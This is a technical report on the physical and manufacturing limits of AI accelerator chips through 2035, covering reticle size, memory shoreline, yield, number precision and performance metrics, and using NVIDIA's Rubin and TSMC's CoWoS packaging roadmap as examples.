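# Physical limits on AI chips through 2035: reticle size, pin bandwidth, hybrid-bonding yield and number precision

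## The parts of an AI accelerator and why their limits differ

An AI accelerator is a processor for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI companies use them to train models, which means adjusting billions of numbers called weights, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. The "chip" a customer buys is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies, that a manufacturer assembles on a common base.

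Accelerators have become faster because transistors shrank, packages came to hold more silicon, memory links sped up, and chips began to compute with shorter numbers. Each of these trends faces a different physical or manufacturing limit, and there is no reason to expect the limits to arrive in the same year. Anyone projecting performance to 2035 therefore needs to know which part of the package each limit affects. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, its 2026 generation, is the example throughout.

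### From the arithmetic units outwards

An accelerator's central parts are its arithmetic units, circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying large grids of numbers, so designers group the units into blocks that multiply small grids at once. NVIDIA calls its blocks Tensor Cores, and its Rubin GPU has 896 of them and 336 billion transistors in total.

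Beside the arithmetic units sits on-chip memory, of a type called SRAM. Reading it is fast and takes little energy, but it takes up a lot of silicon. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory designs for inference chips, puts the delay of SRAM at about 1.5 nanoseconds, against about 100 for memory outside the die, and the energy to read one bit at roughly a twentieth as much. But it estimates that a whole die of SRAM would hold only 256 megabytes, and a large language model needs tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The companies Cerebras and Groq tried to use only SRAM, but according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), both later had to add external memory.

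A compute die consists of arithmetic units, SRAM and the wiring between them. A lithography scanner prints the die's pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, one exposure at a time. Today's scanners have an exposure field of 26 by 33 millimetres, so an ordinary die can be no larger than 858 square millimetres, which is called the reticle limit. Rubin has two compute dies of about this size, side by side, with a fast link between them.

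Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit around the compute dies. Each stack consists of DRAM dies, the ordinary kind of computer memory, on top of a base die that handles communication. Vertical wires run through the silicon, and small solder joints called microbumps connect one layer to the next. Rubin has eight stacks of twelve DRAM dies each, totaling 288 gigabytes.

Compute dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring. A stack of HBM4, the current generation of memory, exchanges data through 2,048 connections, far more than a normal circuit board could route in so little space. The interposer also lets manufacturers build systems larger than the reticle limit allows for a single die, because they can attach several full-sized dies to it and wire them together. *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, a 2024 article by Liu and Wong, explains this approach.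 Mark Liu was then chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips.

The outermost parts are the links to other packages, which are needed for large models that don't fit in a single package. These links use SerDes, circuits that send data serially at high speed over a few wires. They have much lower bandwidth than the memory connection. NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) for a Rubin GPU's links to its neighbours and 19.2 TB/s for its memory.

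### Area grows faster than edge

Arithmetic circuits fill the interior of a die, but most connections leave through its edge. The memory stacks stand beside the compute die, and fast signals degrade over distance, so the circuits that drive those signals (PHYs) must sit close to the border. Engineers call the available edge length the shoreline.

A die's area grows faster than its perimeter. A die of 13 by 16.5 millimetres has an area of about 215 square millimetres and a perimeter of 59 millimetres. Doubling both sides fills the whole exposure field and quadruples the area to 858 square millimetres but only doubles the perimeter to 118 millimetres, so each square millimetre of arithmetic has half as much edge to supply it with data. Smaller transistors worsen the imbalance because they fit more arithmetic into the same area without adding edge. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of NVIDIA's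 GPUs on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Memory can use only part of the die's perimeter. In NVIDIA's 2022 flagship, the H100, HBM occupies two sides of the die and links to other chips share the other two, according to *CXL Is Dead in the AI Era* by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Wu and colleagues use this division to calculate the maximum number of HBM stacks per die. The two long edges of a full-sized die total at most 66 millimetres and an HBM4 stack takes up about 15, so four stacks fit. Two such dies can therefore have eight stacks, the number Rubin has.

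That agreement is weak evidence, because *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026), a study of where to place the memory controller, gives an HBM interface only 8 millimetres of edge rather than 15. The 15-millimetre figure most likely allows for the width of the stack itself, while the 8-millimetre figure covers only the circuit on the compute die. If so, a designer who could place stacks further back, or connect them through something narrower, would have edge to spare.

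Designers are looking for ways around the limited edge of the compute die. *Beyond Host-Side Control* models a denser link from the compute die to the memory's base die. The link would carry 10.5 terabits per second per millimetre of edge, counting both directions, compared with about 2 for the usual interface, and would free 61% of the edge that memory takes up. SemiAnalysis notes that Rubin already moves input and output circuits onto separate small dies. A more radical design puts memory directly on top of the compute die, so that connections run through the whole face and the edge no longer limits memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson favour this kind of stacking for inference, but warn that stacked dies have less surface through which to shed heat.

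### Yield

Yield is the fraction of manufactured units that work. Defect density is the average number of fatal flaws per unit area of a wafer, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. For illustration, if defects fell at random at 0.1 per square centimetre, about 81% of the quarter-sized dies above would have no defects, but only 42% of the full-sized ones would. Real losses are smaller because designers include spare blocks and manufacturers switch off the faulty ones.

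Assembly adds losses that compound with each join. If a stack needs sixteen joins and each succeeds 99% of the time, 85% of stacks survive. A single bad join can also mean scrapping the good dies in the stack.

### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets how finely it can vary. FP32 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits but cuts the fraction to seven, so it covers the same range as FP32 much more coarsely. FP8 has two layouts, one with four exponent bits and one with five.

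FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns, too few to cover the range of values in a neural network. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, gives each small block of numbers a shared scale factor, so the four bits only need to represent each number relative to that scale.

Shorter numbers need less silicon to multiply and fewer bytes to store and move. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the rule of thumb that halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's throughput.

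### The roofline rule

Arithmetic and data transfer overlap in time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Computer architects express this as the roofline rule:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth ÷ bytes per operation)

Bytes per operation is the amount of data a task must fetch from memory for each calculation it performs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses the inverse, operations per byte. Plotted against operations per byte, the maximum speed slopes upward and then goes flat, like a roof. Tasks under the slope are memory-bound, and tasks under the flat part are compute-bound.

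On a roofline plot, the chip's hardware determines where the bandwidth limit meets the compute limit. Rubin performs 17.5 quadrillion FP8 operations per second at peak and reads 19.2 trillion bytes per second, or about 0.0011 bytes per operation. A task that needs more than one byte for every 900 or so operations leaves some of Rubin's arithmetic units idle.

Text generation needs far more bytes per operation. In this phase, called decode, a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a conventional model uses all its weights for every token. If a model with 100 billion weights in FP8, one byte each, serves one user on one Rubin GPU, reading the weights takes 100 GB ÷ 19.2 TB/s, or 5.2 milliseconds. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. Rubin finishes the resulting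 200 billion operations in 0.011 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle for 99.8% of the 5.2-millisecond step. The task needs half a byte per operation, about 450 times what the chip can supply at full speed.

Operators reduce this problem by serving many users together. The chip then reads the weights once for the whole batch, and by Erdil's formula, at about 456 users the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil's simple case assumes short texts, however. Each text also has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far, which the chip must reread for every new token. Users in a batch share the weight reads but not the cache reads, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains.

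Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens in LLaMA 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and at 43 GB for 128,000 tokens. If the 100-billion-weight model had a similar cache, Rubin's remaining memory would hold the caches for about 140 of the short texts. The GPU would then read nearly all its 288 GB at every step, which would take 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 1.6. Even with as many short texts as fit, reading memory would therefore take about nine times as long as the arithmetic, and longer texts would widen the gap.

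Training the same model, by contrast, is limited by computing speed. The model processes whole texts in parallel because the training data already contains each next word. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. For a step covering 65,536 tokens, that gives 39 quadrillion operations, or 2.2 seconds at peak speed. The memory traffic consists mainly of weights, proposed changes to them and the records that the training method keeps for each weight. A generous allowance of 40 bytes per weight gives 4 terabytes, which Rubin moves in 0.2 seconds. (A model of this size would need several GPUs to store those records, but splitting the work shortens both times equally.) The intermediate results that pass between the model's layers add more traffic, but the total would have to grow more than tenfold before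 memory became the limit.

The contrast between the two steps is consistent, but the size of the gap depends on the batch. In *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research proposal for pooling memory between chips, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) compare decode with prefill, the phase in which a model reads its prompt and, as in training, handles all tokens at once. For Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, decode needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. They also find that prefill is becoming more memory-bound as newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the compute-bound share of AI work may shrink.

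The rule gives a ceiling on speed, and real software falls short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) divides bytes by bandwidth in the same way to get the minimum time for a decode step, then compares it with the median of 30 measured steps. Erdil extended the formula to include delays between GPUs and found that commercial services ran two Llama 3 models within a factor of two of the predicted top speed, which is close enough for judging what resource runs out first.

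The two parts of the roof can move separately. In September 2026 NVIDIA lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s but left the headline arithmetic figure alone, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The change raises the calculated time for the single-user decode step above from 4.5 to 5.2 milliseconds and leaves the training step at 2.2 seconds.

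### Four limits

Each limit stops a different thing from improving. The area limit is the amount of silicon that one package can hold. Once packages stop growing, peak arithmetic speed can rise only as fast as transistors get denser and circuits get better. The pin limit is the number of data connections to memory multiplied by the speed of each. When neither can rise, decode stops getting faster, however much arithmetic the package can do. Bonding yield is the share of stacked dies that survive being joined. If it stays too low, memory stacks stop getting taller and designers lose their best way around the limited room for connections at the chip's edge. Yield matters more as manufacturers move from solder to hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper.

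Unlike the other factors, lower precision raises both the arithmetic limit and the memory-bandwidth limit. Going from FP8 to NVFP4 doubles Rubin's peak arithmetic and halves the bytes each weight takes up, so decoding and training both speed up. Both gains will end when numbers cannot lose more bits without damaging the model. Epoch AI thinks that point is close, because common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further cuts.

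## Choosing a performance measure and splitting past growth into its causes

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for AI hardware of 36%, 49% and 150% a year, each for a different quantity. Between 2026 and 2035, a quantity growing 36% a year would increase 16-fold, while one growing 150% a year would increase about 3,800-fold. A forecaster who extends the wrong one can therefore be off by a factor of more than 200, even before considering physical limits.

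The usual candidates are peak speed in a fixed number format, total processing performance, performance per dollar, and speed on real inference work.

### Peak speed and total processing performance

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip performs per second if its arithmetic units never have to wait. Manufacturers list it on datasheets for each number format, usually in petaflops (PF), quadrillions of operations per second. Epoch AI relies mainly on datasheets for its database of more than 180 accelerators. In its older trend, speed at 16 bits grew 36% a year, doubling about every 2.3 years. Its 2022 forecast of when GPU progress would end also used a fixed format.

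Using the same number format for every chip keeps the move to shorter numbers out of the trend. The drawback is that designers no longer put most of their effort into 16-bit arithmetic. Compared with the GB300, NVIDIA's best GPU of 2025, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

Total processing performance (TPP) is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, which puts all number formats on one scale. The US government uses it to set export limits on AI chips. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists 35 petaflops at 4 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits. These figures give 140 quadrillion bit-operations per second at 4 or 8 bits, but 64 quadrillion at 16 bits.

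One chip can have such different TPP values because TPP counts a 16-bit multiplication as two 8-bit ones, although its circuit needs closer to four times the area of an 8-bit one. Designers who favour short formats get more TPP from the same silicon, so a TPP trend still includes some of the gain from lower precision.

Both measures ignore memory and assume that the chip has enough power to run at its peak rate. SemiAnalysis doubted that Rubin CPX, a chip NVIDIA designed for processing prompts, could sustain anything close to its peak. It estimated the chip's rated power at about 800 watts and thought that more than one watt per square millimetre was infeasible.

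### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's newer trend measures TPP per dollar. For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI divides the total TPP of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in large numbers count for more. The data cover 24 chips and twelve quarters, and the fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth at the rates in that interval would produce a gain of between 16-fold and 96-fold by 2035.

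The true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval, which comes from resampling the same twelve quarters, a period with only one big generational change. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Comparing the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, or about 40% a year.

Prices also depend on business decisions. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much TPP per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, but much of that gap exists because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's large margin. If NVIDIA cut its prices, the trend in TPP per dollar would jump without any change in the chips.

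### An index for inference

In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which is meant to account for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

The index is an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at the same time on one fixed task. According to a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the model in this task has 262,000 tokens of text already in its key-value cache and processes about 1,000 new tokens per request. AI agents work in much the same way, adding a little to a long history at every step. Because the chip must hold and read such a large cache, fast arithmetic alone isn't enough for a good score. The estimate also depends on the speed of links between chips and on which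 short number formats the hardware supports.

Epoch AI then applies the index to all AI chips sold to date. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference, since they held about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic. By the index, one GB300 equals eight H200s, NVIDIA's best chip of the previous generation, although the GB300's 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times as high.

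The 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, but not errors in the index itself. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. If every chip reached half its predicted throughput, the growth figure would not change. But older chips with better-tuned software may come closer to their predictions, and then 4.6 would be too high.

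The 4.6 rate also should not be extended to 2035. The move from H200 to GB300 was unusually large, and Epoch AI estimates that Rubin has only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. That is less than the growth of the whole stock, so Epoch AI expects a slowdown.

### Measured speed

Benchmarks on real systems avoid the modelling but bring in other variables. AA-AgentPerf, from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code and measures how many agents a system can serve while keeping to a minimum output speed and a maximum wait for the first token. NVIDIA reports that on this test the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. Epoch AI's eightfold figure is per chip and assumes much longer texts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

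The published gains of Rubin over the GB300 vary even more:

- Epoch AI's index gives 2.2 times per chip.
- In MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*. The same article gives a gain of more than ten times per watt when serving Kimi K3.
- Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, gives NVIDIA's own measurement for coding agents, up to 30 times per megawatt.

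Much of this spread comes from how fast each user's text has to appear. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's gain rises from 10 to 30 times as the required speed per user goes up. At the highest speeds the older system presumably serves very few users, so the ratio is large even if Rubin serves only a modest number.

Software also complicates the use of measured speed. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that tuning alone raised NVIDIA's results by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware, and AMD's by about 20%. Extrapolating from measured speeds would credit those gains to the chips. So although measured speed is the best guide to what a buyer gets today, it is a poor guide to the limits of silicon.

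### From the P100 to the GB300

NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 was its last flagship without Tensor Cores. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance for 5.5 times the price, after inflation. NVIDIA's datasheets reproduce the 200. The P100 sold as a plug-in card performs 18.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.3 quadrillion bit-operations. The GB300 performs 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations, or 60 quadrillion bit-operations. (A faster version of the P100 would bring the ratio down to 177.)

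TPP is a product of five quantities:

TPP = dies per package × area per die × transistors per unit of area × clock speed × bit-operations per transistor per clock cycle

The last is what is left when the others have been accounted for, and it reflects the chip's design.

| Cause | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per package | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 8% |
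| Area per die | 610 mm² | about 800 mm² | 1.3 | 3% |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 130 million | 5.2 | 20% |
| Clock speed | 1.3 GHz | about 1.9 GHz | 1.5 | 4% |
| Design: bit-operations per cycle per million transistors | 15 | 152 | 10 | 29% |
| TPP (quadrillion bit-operations per second) | 0.3 | 60 | 200 | 80% |

The GB300's die area and clock speed are estimates made for this report. An error in the area would shift some of the gain between area and density, but would not change the rise in transistor count from 15.3 billion to 208 billion. An error in the clock speed would change the gain shown in the design row.

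Design is the largest factor, and most of its gain came in a single step. The P100 did its matrix arithmetic on general-purpose cores, which spend much of their circuitry on fetching instructions and numbers for each small calculation. A Tensor Core multiplies whole blocks of numbers per instruction. The V100 of 2017 was the first chip with Tensor Cores, and it performed about 62 bit-operations per cycle per million transistors, four times as many as the P100. Over the next eight years that figure rose only another 2.5-fold, or about 12% a year. Extending the 29% in the table to 2035 gives a tenfold gain from design, while 12% gives less than threefold. The lower rate is more defensible, unless somebody finds another change as large as the Tensor Core.

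The GB300's dies are already close to the reticle limit, so die area cannot grow much more. Density and the number of dies can still grow.

The table uses TPP, so it leaves out most of the gain from shorter numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 performs 2.5 PF, 134 times the P100's speed. Its 4-bit speed is 15 PF, six times higher. Shorter numbers account for a factor of four, and extra 4-bit capacity that NVIDIA built into the chip accounts for the remaining 1.5. SemiAnalysis points out that NVIDIA got this 1.5-fold increase over the earlier Blackwell chip, the B200, on the same manufacturing process. Comparing the GB300's 4-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed therefore gives an 800-fold gain, which combines a 134-fold hardware gain at a fixed format with a 6-fold gain from the move to 4-bit numbers.

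Memory bandwidth rose only about 11-fold between the two chips, from 0.73 to 8 TB/s.

Epoch AI's figures give a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar over nine years. That is 49% a year, the same as Epoch's trend since 2023. The match is partly luck, since it depends on the prices of two particular chips, but it suggests that the rate isn't just a product of the recent boom.

### Rubin as the 2026 baseline

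The table compares one Rubin package, as NVIDIA sells it in the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, with one GB300. The arithmetic speeds are for dense computation, in which the chip performs every multiplication.

| Per package | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |
| 16-bit speed | 2.5 PF | 4 PF | 1.6 |
| 8-bit speed | 5 PF | 17.5 PF | 3.5 |
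| 4-bit speed | 15 PF | 35 PF | 2.3 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |
| Links to other GPUs | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7 |

Rubin's 16-bit speed rose by the same factor as its transistor count. Any larger gain was in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, the extra transistors come with a move to N3P, a newer TSMC process.

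The table omits NVIDIA's best-known number for Rubin, 50 PF, because it depends on compression. NVIDIA lists it as 4-bit inference speed and notes that it is a sparse specification. The method is 2:4 sparsity, in which the chip keeps two of every four numbers and skips the multiplications for the others. NVIDIA says that in attention, the step in which a model weighs each token against the rest of the text, Rubin stores the resulting scores in compressed form and later uses only the scores that remain. Skipping half the multiplications could in theory double the dense speed from 35 PF to 70 PF, but NVIDIA claims a speedup of 1.4 times.

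Operators have to switch this method on in their inference software, though NVIDIA says most models need no changes. ServeTheHome noted that one of NVIDIA's accuracy demonstrations, a pair of near-identical portraits, was a single handpicked example. NVIDIA's 35 PF figure for 4-bit training involves no skipping, so it is the safer number to build on, though it doesn't measure how much quality a model loses at 4 bits.

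Launch coverage often compared sparse figures with dense ones. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reported that Rubin has five times the inference performance of Blackwell, comparing Rubin's 50 PF with the 10 PF dense speed of the first Blackwell chips. A footnote in NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet shows the same mismatch, with sparse Rubin plotted against dense B200. When both are measured at dense speed, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as those early Blackwell chips and 2.3 times as fast as the GB300.

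The version of Rubin also matters. In NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, the memory bandwidth listed since September works out to about 16 TB/s per GPU, according to TechRadar, and the 8-bit speed works out to about 16 PF per GPU.

The estimates below start from the rack version in the table, using its dense 8-bit speed for arithmetic. Gains from shorter numbers are a separate factor, and arithmetic and memory are estimated separately because of the roofline rule.

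### Errors that inflate a projection

The easiest mistake is to count precision twice. The 800-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 already includes the move from 16 to 4 bits, so a forecaster who multiplies it by four for shorter numbers gets a meaningless 3,200. The mistake is harder to spot with TPP. Rubin's TPP is the same at 4 bits as at 8, because the chip does twice as many operations but each counts half as much. A forecaster who doubles a TPP trend to account for 4-bit arithmetic therefore adds a gain that TPP is designed to cancel.

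Another error is to compare a single die with a two-die package. Half of the gain in silicon area that a modern package shows over the P100 can come from the second die, and the GB300 has 200 times the P100's TPP per package but only 100 times per die. Either basis works if the forecaster uses it consistently. Extending the growth per package, which already includes the extra die, and then multiplying by a forecast of more dies per package counts the added dies twice. NVIDIA's naming adds to the confusion. In 2025 it said it would call the Rubin rack NVL144, counting dies, and in 2026 it went back to NVL72, counting packages. The rack's 3,600 PF of sparse 4-bit speed is 25 PF per die or 50 PF per package.

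The largest error is to mistake growth in total computing power for growth per chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which is the 150% rate above. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the installed total has grown even faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most of that growth came from higher spending. In Epoch AI's price data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together these increases raised the computing power sold per quarter 40-fold, but better chips at better prices contributed only the factor of 2.5.

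## Estimating how much silicon one package can hold

Dies have little room left to grow, so packages can gain much more silicon only by holding more dies. How many they can hold by 2035 depends on the size of one exposure, the share of dies that work, how large an interposer manufacturers can build, and how much heat they can remove.

### The exposure field

A scanner projects light from a mask, a plate that carries an enlarged pattern of one layer of the chip. Standard masks are six inches square and hold a pattern of up to 104 by 132 millimetres. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold in both directions, which sets the reticle limit at 26 by 33 millimetres.

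The finest layers of current AI chips are printed by extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Its newest scanners, called high-NA EUV, print finer detail by collecting a wider cone of light, which raises the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. But an EUV mask is a mirror whose coating reflects poorly when light strikes it far from perpendicular, and a wider cone would send more light at such angles. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML Dilemma*, ASML had to choose between a larger mask and a smaller exposure field, and it took the smaller field. As van Gerven (2024) explains in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*, the new optics shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction. The 132-millimetre side of the pattern becomes 16.5 millimetres on the wafer, and the field falls to 429 square millimetres.

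Intel already uses these scanners to print selected layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, made on its 18A process, with yields that match the older scanners', according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Killian's *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (2025) reports that Intel's next process, 14A, will probably be its first to rely heavily on high-NA, with production expected in the first half of 2027. Samsung has ordered high-NA scanners for its 1.4-nanometre logic process, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. TechSpot reports that Samsung and SK hynix both aim to use them for DRAM in 2028.

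TSMC, whose plans matter most for AI chips, is starting later and intends to use high-NA lithography in volume from 2030, according to its joint announcement with ASML (2026). TSMC (2026) schedules its A14 process for 2028 and the A13 and A12 versions for 2029, so AI chips on all three will probably be made on full-field scanners at first.

TSMC will start using high-NA EUV in 2030 with today's masks, which limit it to half fields (van Gerven, 2026, *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*). ASML and TSMC want a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and production by 2033. These larger masks would restore the field to its present size but not enlarge it. The reticle limit will therefore most likely stay at 858 square millimetres through 2035, except for about three years when TSMC prints its finest layers in half fields.

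During those years designers can either make smaller dies or stitch, which means printing a layer in two exposures that meet at a seam. Intel offers customers both options, according to its joint statement with ASML (2026). Stitching requires tighter alignment at the seam (Braun, *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*), and it slows production. Tom's Hardware reports that one planned scanner would process 190 wafers an hour without stitching and 160 with it. Intel and ASML measured alignment to within 0.6 nanometres and said that stitching carries no penalty, but SemiAnalysis was not convinced.

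### Yield with and without spare cores

If fatal defects land at random with density D, a die of area A has A × D of them on average. The chance that it has none is the Poisson yield:

Y = exp(−A·D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a full-field die averages 0.858 defects, which gives the 42% yield cited earlier. A half-field die averages 0.429 defects and has a 65% yield.

Using two half-field dies in place of one full-field die improves yield only if the manufacturer tests the dies first and joins only the good ones. Without testing, both dies in a pair would be good 42% of the time (65% of 65%), which is the same as the yield of a full-field die. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) counts 72 H100-sized dies on a wafer. If those were full-field dies, about 30 would be free of defects. The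 same wafer would give 144 half-field dies, of which 94 would be good, enough for 47 pairs.

Defects tend to cluster, so the formula underestimates the yield of large dies. The cost model in *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses a common correction, the negative binomial yield Y = (1 + A·D/c)^(−c), where a smaller c means more clustering. With c = 3, the full-field yield rises to 47% and the half-field yield to 67%.

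Spare cores raise yield much more. NVIDIA's H100 has 144 cores on the silicon and needs 132 of them, so up to 12 can be defective, as Willison notes in *100x Defect Tolerance*. Dies average fewer than one defect each, so 12 spares are almost always enough to cover the defects that land in cores. A defect in a circuit without a spare can still ruin the die. If spares protect 80% of the die's area, only defects in the other 20% are fatal, and the full-field yield rises from 42% to 84%. Even on a perfect die, however, 8% of the H100's cores go unused.

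Spare cores also reduce the yield advantage of small dies. Under the same 80% assumption, a half-field die yields 92%, so splitting recovers only 9% more silicon, compared with 54% without spare cores. The main reason to use several dies in a chip like Rubin is therefore the reticle limit, with yield second.

### What the links between dies cost

Splitting a die also adds a link between the pieces. Suppose two half-field dies exchange 10 TB/s, about half of Rubin's memory bandwidth. A dense test link by Intel and the packaging company SPIL carried more than 265 gigabytes per second per square millimetre and used 0.24 picojoules per bit, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report on the year's main packaging conference. At those figures, the 10 TB/s link would take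 up 38 square millimetres on each die and draw 19 watts.

The test link joined a logic die to a memory chip directly beneath it. Wires between neighbouring dies are longer, so these figures are a minimum for links between them. Even that minimum of 38 square millimetres is 9% of a half-field die, which cancels the 9% that splitting recovers when the die has spare cores. If TSMC's customers have to use half fields in the early 2030s, they will lose little silicon.

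A larger package needs more links between dies. Ten dies in two rows of five have 13 neighbouring pairs. With 10 TB/s between each pair, the links would draw about 250 watts and occupy about 1,000 square millimetres, an eighth of the combined area of ten 800-square-millimetre dies.

### From 5.5 reticles to 14

TSMC builds such packages with a method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places tested dies and memory stacks on a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer apart, and mounts each piece on an organic board called the substrate. TSMC gives interposer sizes as multiples of the 858-square-millimetre reticle.

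The largest version of CoWoS in volume production covers 5.5 reticles. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports yields above 98% for several customers' AI chips, reaching 99% for some. These are assembly yields and don't include losses in making the dies. The table combines TSMC's announcements with details from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* and TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

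| Planned production | Size in reticles | Area (mm²) | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (now in production) | 5.5 | 4,700 | up to 12 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 | 12 or more |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | 20 |
| 2029 | over 14 | over 12,000 | up to 24 |
| 2029, system on wafer | over 40 | over 34,000 | up to 64 |

Memory shares the interposer with compute, so a 14-reticle package holds fewer than 14 compute dies. TSMC describes it as about 10 large compute dies plus 20 HBM stacks. If each stack occupies about 165 square millimetres (15 millimetres of edge and an assumed depth of 11), 20 of them take up 3,300 square millimetres. That leaves 8,700, enough for ten dies of 800 square millimetres with a small margin for gaps. Ten full-field dies would leave almost no room for gaps.

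TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) puts Rubin's interposer at 5.5 reticles, so its two compute dies fill only about a third of the area. Memory, the small input and output dies, and the space between parts take up the rest. Enlarging Rubin to 14 reticles in the same proportions would give 5 compute dies and 20 memory stacks, which is the same memory as TSMC's example but half the arithmetic capacity. Since text generation already leaves most of Rubin's arithmetic capacity idle, customers may well prefer a package with closer to five compute dies than ten.

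The largest number in TSMC's roadmap includes stacked dies. TSMC expects a 2029 package to hold 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end 2024 package, Tom's Hardware reports. This assumes 12 times as many dies (24 instead of two) and four times the transistor density. But the 24 dies are stacked in pairs, so they fill only 12 places on the interposer. The article notes that the lower die in each pair may overheat, and that many designs use it for cache instead of arithmetic. Counting only the upper dies would reduce the factor from 48 to 24. The 2024 baseline also inflates the ratio, because it uses TSMC's older N7 process, which few top AI chips used that year.

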